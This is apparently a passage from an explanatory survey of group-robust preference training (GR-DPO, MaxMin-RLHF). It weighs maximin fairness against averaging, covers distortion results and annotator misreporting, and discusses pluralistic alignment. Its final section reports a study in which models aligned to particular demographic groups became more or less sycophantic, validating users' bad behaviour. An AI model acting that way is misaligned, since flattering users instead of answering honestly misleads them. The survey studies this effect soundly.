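Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. They found that MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority share of about 20% before the minority's results approached the majority's. The method estimates a group's preferences only from a reward model fitted to that group's own pairs. With few pairs, it optimizes for a poor estimate of what the minority wants. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, a 1% minority supplies 100, and the upper bound on the error of its reward estimate is roughly ten times what it would be with all 10,000.

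Their remedy is to share data across groups. They model each group's reward as a weighted mix of a few underlying traits, such as a taste for brevity. They learn the traits from everyone's preference pairs, then estimate each group's weights. In practice, the reward model has one layer that all groups share and a separate output for each group. In their theory, every group's estimation error shrinks as the whole dataset grows. That is too optimistic for a tiny group, because its weights can only be estimated from its own pairs.

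They tested the remedy on film reviews, with GPT-2, and on school mathematics, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The scores below measure how well the answers satisfied the minority:

| Minority share | Film reviews, MaxMin | Film reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
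| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Training on the minority's true preferences would give 0.808 for film reviews and 0.415 for mathematics. In this table, unlike in the original experiment, the majority wants short film reviews, and the minority wants reviews that are positive and, to a lesser extent, short. This overlap suits a method that learns from shared traits. SharedRep-RLHF also raised the majority's score, from 0.445 to 0.693, when the minority share was 1%.

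The two groups' preferences conflict more sharply in the mathematics test. The majority mainly wants brief solutions and the minority mainly wants long, step-by-step ones, though both give some weight to correctness. Sharing data helped minorities of up to 10% but hurt those of 15% and 20%, probably because a larger group has enough data of its own and the majority's pairs then add bias. MaxMin-RLHF's score was lower with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, which suggests results vary considerably between training runs.

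A third test, on dialogue, had a majority that mainly valued harmlessness and a minority that valued only helpfulness. The majority had the lower reward, so it was the group to protect under the maximin rule. With a 1% minority, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. Mukherjee and colleagues emphasize the minority's gain, but the outcome was worse under the maximin rule, which both methods are meant to follow.

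The 20% threshold does not apply directly to GR-DPO, which trains one model, with group labels, on every group's preference pairs and so already shares most of what it learns across groups. But a small group's preferences are still hard to learn, because giving the group more weight adds no information about what it wants.

### Related methods and independent comparisons

*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) modifies DeepSeek's algorithm and, despite the similar name, is not a version of GR-DPO. DeepSeek's algorithm samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the set's average. The personalized version compares each answer's reward with the average past reward for similar users, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of those past rewards. It gives no priority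 to the worst-off group.

Wang and colleagues motivate the change with a pass-or-fail example. If answers for three groups pass 90%, 10% and 50% of the time, the average strength of the training signal under DeepSeek's method is 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0, so the 50% group has the most influence. But their formula gives the same three numbers if every prompt within a group has the same pass rate. The two methods differ only when some prompts are harder than others for the same group, so the example does not explain the gains they report.

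In their main test, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted which film a user would watch next, with users sorted into ten clusters by age, gender and occupation. The personalized method raised accuracy from 71.9% to 75.7% and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served clusters from 12.5 to 11.3 percentage points. A simpler variant, which normalized rewards by cluster within each batch, reached 73.7% with a gap of 11.2 points. Variational preference learning, which infers a hidden preference for each user, was almost as accurate as the personalized method, at 75.3%, but its gap was 23.2 points. When the researchers assigned users to clusters at random, the personalized method lost its advantage. They did not compare it with GR-DPO or GR-IPO.

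Few independent studies have tested group robust preference optimization. *FinRegQA-EU* (Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to questions about European financial regulation, using Llama 3.2 and 100 test questions. Ordinary DPO and the group robust method both gave more concise answers than supervised fine-tuning and had the highest citation accuracy among the fine-tuned models. The preference pairs came from automated judges and deliberately corrupted answers, so the study did not test how the method affects minorities among human annotators.

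In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) simulated 60 annotators who, on average, favoured answers signed with names associated with a particular gender and race. Ordinary DPO raised the model's probability of using the favoured signature from 0.5 to 0.96. Their method, which estimates each annotator's bias separately from the quality of the answer, removed 81% to 95% of that shift. Reweighting annotator groups cannot remove a bias that every group shares, so worst-group training may serve all the annotators well while the model still disfavours the people whose names they marked down.

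*TPO* (2026) points to a further limit of GR-DPO and MaxMin-RLHF, which both guard against changes in the mix of groups but treat each group's prompts and preferences as fixed. A model that performs well for Egyptians on these survey questions may still perform poorly when they ask about something else or their preferences change.

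## Should the worst-off group set the target? Objections and alternatives

Ramesh and colleagues promise "equitable performance across all groups" and largely assume that this requires the maximin rule, under which the best model is the one whose worst-served group fares best. The rule goes well beyond premise 3, because a developer can find it unacceptable to serve one group much worse than the rest and still want to weigh that group's gains against other groups' losses.

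### The case for the maximin rule

The philosopher John Rawls gives the best-known defence in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagines people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what place they will have in it, and argues that they would accept inequalities only if these benefit the least advantaged. He thought maximin was reasonable when people cannot estimate the probabilities, care little for gains above the guaranteed minimum, and risk outcomes they could hardly accept.

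A developer partly meets the first condition, since the people who use a model may differ a lot from those who rated its answers. The other two fit less well, because most users would value an answer that is better than adequate, and few bad answers are intolerable, although some are in medicine or law. Rawls also meant the rule for a society's basic institutions and for goods such as income and opportunity. In 1974 he wrote that it was not intended for small-scale situations such as how a doctor should treat patients. Applying it to the loss on preference pairs extends it well beyond that purpose, though a model that a whole population relies on may be closer to an institution than to a doctor's practice.

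A second line of support comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. MaxMin-RLHF takes its objective from the egalitarian rule in Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, which ranks options by the welfare of whoever fares worst. Applying the rule requires knowing who is worse off, but not by how much.

Sen also objected that maximizing total welfare sends resources to the people who convert them into welfare most efficiently. A disabled person who gets less out of each unit of income would therefore receive less income. Training on the average loss tends to do the same when capacity is limited, because it favours the groups whose loss is easiest to reduce. That is a good reason to give extra weight to a group that is hard to learn, but it does not show that the group should have absolute priority.

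### Tiny gains and large losses

The economist John Harsanyi attacked absolute priority in "Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?" (1975). In one of his examples, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy, while the second has terminal cancer and would gain only a little time. Maximin favours treating the second patient, who is worse off with or without the drug.

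Group losses can produce the same result. Suppose a developer must choose between two models that serve ten groups of equal size. The first has a loss of 0.69 on one group, no better than guessing, and 0.33 on the other nine. The second has a loss of 0.68 on all ten. Maximin selects the second model, which lowers the worst-served group's loss by only 0.01 and makes predictions for the other nine barely better than guessing.

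Rawls had anticipated such examples and thought them too abstract to matter, because in a real society the prospects of the worst-off tend to rise along with everyone else's. Whether the same is true for language models is an empirical question. Groups hardly compete when the model has group labels and enough capacity, but Harsanyi's worry looks more realistic when everyone has to share the same answers.

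*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on shared answers. It estimated the preferences of 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment dataset and calculated how each annotator would fare under several ways of combining those preferences. Under both RLHF and the rule that maximizes average welfare, some annotators did worse than if the model had picked between two answers at random. Setting a minimum welfare for everyone removed these harms, but average welfare fell further as the minimum rose. Most of that loss came from protecting a small number of people. A group's welfare averages over such people, so protecting groups instead of individuals would probably reduce average welfare less.

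Harsanyi's more formal argument, a 1955 theorem, assumes that society's preferences between risky options obey the standard axioms of expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. It follows that society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities, which rules out maximin.

The axioms are open to dispute, and language models provide a good example because they can randomize. Suppose two equally large groups want opposite answers, A and B, to a prompt. With equal weights, the sum of the groups' expected satisfaction is the same for always answering A, always answering B and flipping a coin, whereas maximin, applied to each group's expected satisfaction, ranks the coin flip highest. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that the coin flip is fairer, and many people would agree.

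### Levelling down

The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a different objection, to the view that equality is good in itself. That view implies that making the better-off worse off is in one respect an improvement, even when it benefits nobody.

Maximin never ranks a purely harmful change as an improvement, but it also doesn't rank it as a loss if the harmed group ends up no worse off than the worst-served one. One remedy is to break ties by comparing the second-worst group, then the third. Another, in Wojtowicz and colleagues' framework, is to find the highest minimum that everyone can have and then maximize weighted average welfare subject to that minimum. The result is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse.

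Parfit's objection applies more directly to some of the evidence for the method. Ramesh and colleagues count a smaller gap in loss between countries as a success, but the gap would also shrink if the best-served country did worse. The evidence that supports their claim is the improvement in the worst-served country's loss and accuracy.

### Between the worst case and the average

The trade-off parameter χ, described earlier, addresses Harsanyi's objection by giving the worst group's gains a finite weight. With ten equally weighted groups and χ = 0.5, lowering the worst group's loss counts 11 times as much as lowering another group's loss by the same amount. In the ten-group example, the compromise selects the first model unless χ exceeds about 0.97.

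With a floor, the developer instead maximizes average welfare subject to a minimum for each person or group. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to maximizing a weighted sum in which only those who would otherwise fall below the minimum get extra weight. Of the available rules, this may be the closest to premise 3, because it forbids very bad service without requiring developers to keep pursuing small gains for whoever is worst off. It does require them to choose the minimum and to measure welfare on a scale that makes it meaningful.

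Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, apply a graded priority to data collection. They consider a developer who can afford human labels for only some preference pairs and uses an AI model to guess the rest. The guesses are less accurate for some people than for others. Their algorithm repeatedly buys the label with the greatest estimated benefit, which is the expected reduction in error multiplied by

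w·(U + ε)^(ρ − 1)

where U measures how accurately the data currently represent that person, w is a fixed priority chosen by the developer, and ε is a small constant. At ρ = 1, only w and the reduction in error matter. As ρ falls, poorly represented people count for more, and for a sufficiently negative ρ the best allocation is the maximin one, provided that allocation is unique. At ρ = −5 and ε = 0.5, the values they used in their main tests, a given improvement for someone at U = 0.6 counts about four times as much as for someone at U = 0.9.

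They tested the algorithm on synthetic preferences for role-played characters, using true labels for 20% of the pairs. When the algorithm gave priority to a designated group and to poorly represented characters, training on the resulting data closed 75% to 86% of the gap in preference prediction between using only AI labels and using only true labels. The preferences came from simulated characters, so the result is weak evidence about real minorities. But the approach can supply information about small groups that reweighting cannot.

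### Does averaging need repair?

Some of the harm that critics attribute to averaging comes from averaging people's choices instead of their utilities. Preference pairs record which answer people chose, but not how strongly they preferred it. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) therefore ask whether training on such choices satisfies users even on average. They measure this with distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility users get from the trained model, so 1 is ideal.

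A version of their proof shows how pooled data can hide the strength of a minority's preference. Suppose 17% of users get a utility of 1 from one answer and 0 from any other, while the remaining 83% get 0 from that answer and 0.1 from any other. With a typical amount of randomness in people's choices, every comparison in the pooled data comes out at 50/50, because the minority's strong preference offsets the majority's weak one. Yet the minority's answer gives an average utility of 0.17, about twice the 0.083 of any other answer. A utilitarian would side with the minority if the data showed how strong each group's preference was.

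How much utility such ambiguity can cost depends on how reliably people choose the answer they find more useful. If κ measures this reliability (it is unrelated to DPO's β), the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per user is

(κ/2)·(e^κ + 1)/(e^κ − 1)

This is about 1.08 at κ = 1 and 2.07 at κ = 4, the value in the example above. It gets worse as κ rises because people who always choose their favourite reveal nothing about how strongly they prefer it.

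Gölz and colleagues found that RLHF can do far worse than this, with a distortion that grows exponentially in κ. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) trace the exponential growth to a mismatch between the answers annotators compare and those the reference model tends to give. A version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards has a distortion proportional to κ when there is no mismatch, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. When there is one, distortion grows in proportion to κ times a measure of the mismatch. Developers who collect comparisons of their own model's answers therefore have a lower risk of high distortion than those who reuse a dataset built from other models.

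This result weakens the claim that diverse preferences make ordinary RLHF unsuitable. It does not affect premise 3, because a model can be nearly optimal on average and still serve a small group very badly.

### Who counts as a group?

The outcome under any rule depends on how the population is divided. Suppose a model's loss is 0.3 for young women and older men and 0.7 for older women and young men, and the four groups are equal in size. The average loss is then 0.5 for every age group and both genders, so worst-group training by age or by gender would have no gap to correct.

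Splitting the population by every combination of attributes avoids this but leaves little data in each part, since ten overlapping groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations. To avoid this problem, *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proposes an algorithm that keeps a separate mixture of answers for each group and serves each user a blend of the mixtures for all of that user's groups. After each comparison, the algorithm updates the mixtures and gives more weight in the blend to any group whose own mixture would have done better than the blend.

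The guarantee covers every listed group at once, including overlapping ones. It compares each group's result with the best single mixture of answers for that group, and in this respect it resembles regret more than worst-group loss. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but small groups still increase it as much as they do in GR-DPO's convergence bound.

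Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age, gender and expertise. The worst group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.12 for choosing a coffee at random and 1.28 for a method that learned one mixture for everybody. Training on the whole population raised average welfare but left some groups worse off than a random choice would have, much as premise 2 predicts. The experiment involved one question with four fixed answers, and the researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a sample of the data, so it was very different from training a chat model.

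These methods require data on who belongs to which group. Where the groups are unknown, Ramesh and colleagues suggest finding them by clustering, expert consultation or similar means. Clustering annotators by their choices picks out people who actually disagree, but a very small minority may not form its own cluster. Clusters are also hard to use once the model is deployed, because a new user can say which country they live in but not which cluster they belong to.

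The survey test's training pairs left out minorities within the known groups. If 55% of Egyptians choose one option and 45% another, every Egyptian pair for that question marks the first as preferred. The worst-group rule protects Egypt's majority from being outweighed by other countries but does nothing for the 45%. A dissenting minority may even lose influence if its country gets more weight. Training on individual responses would at least have kept the disagreement in the data.

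### Which preferences deserve protection?

A model may fit a group's preferences poorly because it does not reproduce the group's errors or prejudices. Worst-group training treats this the same way as neglect of the group. For example, if pretraining and earlier fine-tuning have made a model accurate about vaccines, it will have a high loss on annotators who reward false claims about them, and the algorithm will give those annotators more weight.

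Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that no group should be able to adjust certain objectives. They say models should aim for competence while remaining factually accurate, honest and lawful. Within these limits, they welcome pluralism in form, such as language and local conventions, and in real trade-offs, such as growth against conservation. They point out that many widely held preferences would be hard to defend as a training target. In one international survey, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe on duty is never justifiable. UNICEF estimates that about 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment.

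One objection is that the floor reflects one culture's values. Kazeev and Phan concede that any defence of the floor comes from a tradition, but reply that each part of it can be judged by something other than opinion. For instance, accuracy can be judged by the facts and competence by results.

The reply works better for some of their examples than for others. Advice to hit children conflicts with evidence of harm, so the competence requirement excludes it. A preference for marrying within one's caste need not involve any factual error, dishonesty or crime, yet they say a model should not endorse caste segregation. Excluding that preference requires a moral principle that the floor does not contain. Utilitarians have needed such a principle too, as when Harsanyi left sadism, envy and malice out of his sum.

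GR-DPO can be combined with a floor. Before computing any group's loss, developers could remove preference pairs that reward answers below the floor. Alternatively, they could require every group's answers to meet it. Someone would still have to decide which pairs to remove, and that decision could harm a minority more than any choice of weights.

### Could a group gain weight by misreporting?

GR-DPO gives more weight to groups with high losses, so a group that shares a model with others can benefit from appearing hard to fit. Suppose two groups of the same size share one set of answers to two prompts. On the first prompt, one group prefers X nine times in ten and the other prefers Y nine times in ten. On the second, both prefer X nine times in ten. If everyone chooses honestly, worst-group training produces an even split on the first prompt and a 90% preference for X on the second.

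Now suppose the group that favours Y chooses at random on the second prompt. Its loss rises, and its weight increases from 0.50 to about 0.60. The modelled preference for Y on the first prompt rises to 58%, while the preference for X on the second falls to 66%. With β = 0.1, these preferences correspond to a 96% chance of Y on the first prompt and a chance of X above 99% on the second. Choosing at random therefore helps the group get its preferred answer on the disputed first prompt and barely reduces its chance of getting the answer it prefers on the second.

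This trick doesn't work against fixed weights, but a simpler one does. If the same group exaggerates on the first prompt by always choosing Y, equal weights move the modelled preference for Y to 55%, so Y makes up 88% of answers at β = 0.1. Worst-group training keeps the modelled preference at 50% because it reduces the group's weight in response.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that ordinary RLHF is immune to misreporting in the special case where annotators always choose the answer they prefer, because they then have no room to exaggerate. Random dictatorship, which follows the wishes of one randomly chosen person, also resists misreporting, and a single model can at least approximate its average effect. The worst case under random dictatorship is severe because the rule can impose a majority's mild preference on a minority that strongly opposes it, although the researchers did not find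 this pattern in their four datasets.

Either kind of manipulation requires many annotators to coordinate, and paid annotators usually have little at stake. If the prompt names the group and the model can fit each group separately, the groups don't have to compete over a shared answer. The risk is greatest when organized groups give feedback on a model they will share with their opponents.

### Three kinds of pluralism

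Work on pluralistic alignment, which aims to build AI systems for people whose values differ, distinguishes three goals. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton pluralist model sets out the range of positions that people reasonably hold. A steerable model answers from a given perspective, such as one that puts access for people with limited mobility first. A distributional model gives each answer as often as people in some population do.

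With group labels, GR-DPO is steerable because it is meant to answer as the named group would. The survey test's stated goal was distributional, but its training pairs made the goal steerable. Success at one goal does not imply success at another. In Wu and Bodhwani's hypothetical example, 80% of one group and 20% of another prefer option A, and a model that reverses the two figures still matches the combined population perfectly.

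Steerability does not determine what a model should say when it does not know the user's group, as in many conversations. A developer has at least three options, none of which depends on the worst-group rule. The model could guess from the user's language or earlier messages, at the risk of stereotyping. It could ask, which is reasonable for a question about contract law but intrusive for one about religion. Or it could describe the main positions, as Kazeev and Phan recommend for legitimate disagreements.

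### Side effects of training for a group

Training a model to match a group's opinions can also change how it behaves on unrelated questions. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) adapted four open models to each of 13 American demographic groups, using prompts, supervised fine-tuning or DPO. They measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, on questions that contained no hint of the user's identity.

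The side effects differed by group and did not all go in the same direction. Training with DPO on Democrats' opinions made three of the four models more inclined to validate users who described their own bad behaviour, while training on Republicans' opinions made all four less inclined to do so. The Democrat-trained models were also less likely to abandon a correct answer when challenged. Averaging the seven measures into one score hid at least half of the change. Some of these shifts may not be sycophancy, because a model that has learned a group's views on family duty will judge a family quarrel differently even if it has no tendency to please users.

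The intended benefits were uneven too. DPO improved the match with every group's most common opinions, but it widened the gap between the best- and worst-served groups within each demographic category. The difference was statistically clear for politics, gender and marital status. In the politics category, Democrats started ahead and gained more, roughly doubling the gap. The gaps widened even though groups within a category had the same number of training pairs, so importance weighting would have changed nothing.

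Ramesh and colleagues designed their method for that situation, but Zhao and colleagues trained a separate model for each group and did not test worst-group training. They trained each model only once, and they caution that unequal gains are not in themselves unfair, since some groups' opinions may be less consistent or further from the original model's. Giving a lagging group more weight might close the gap in opinion match but could also enlarge the side effects of training on that group's opinions.
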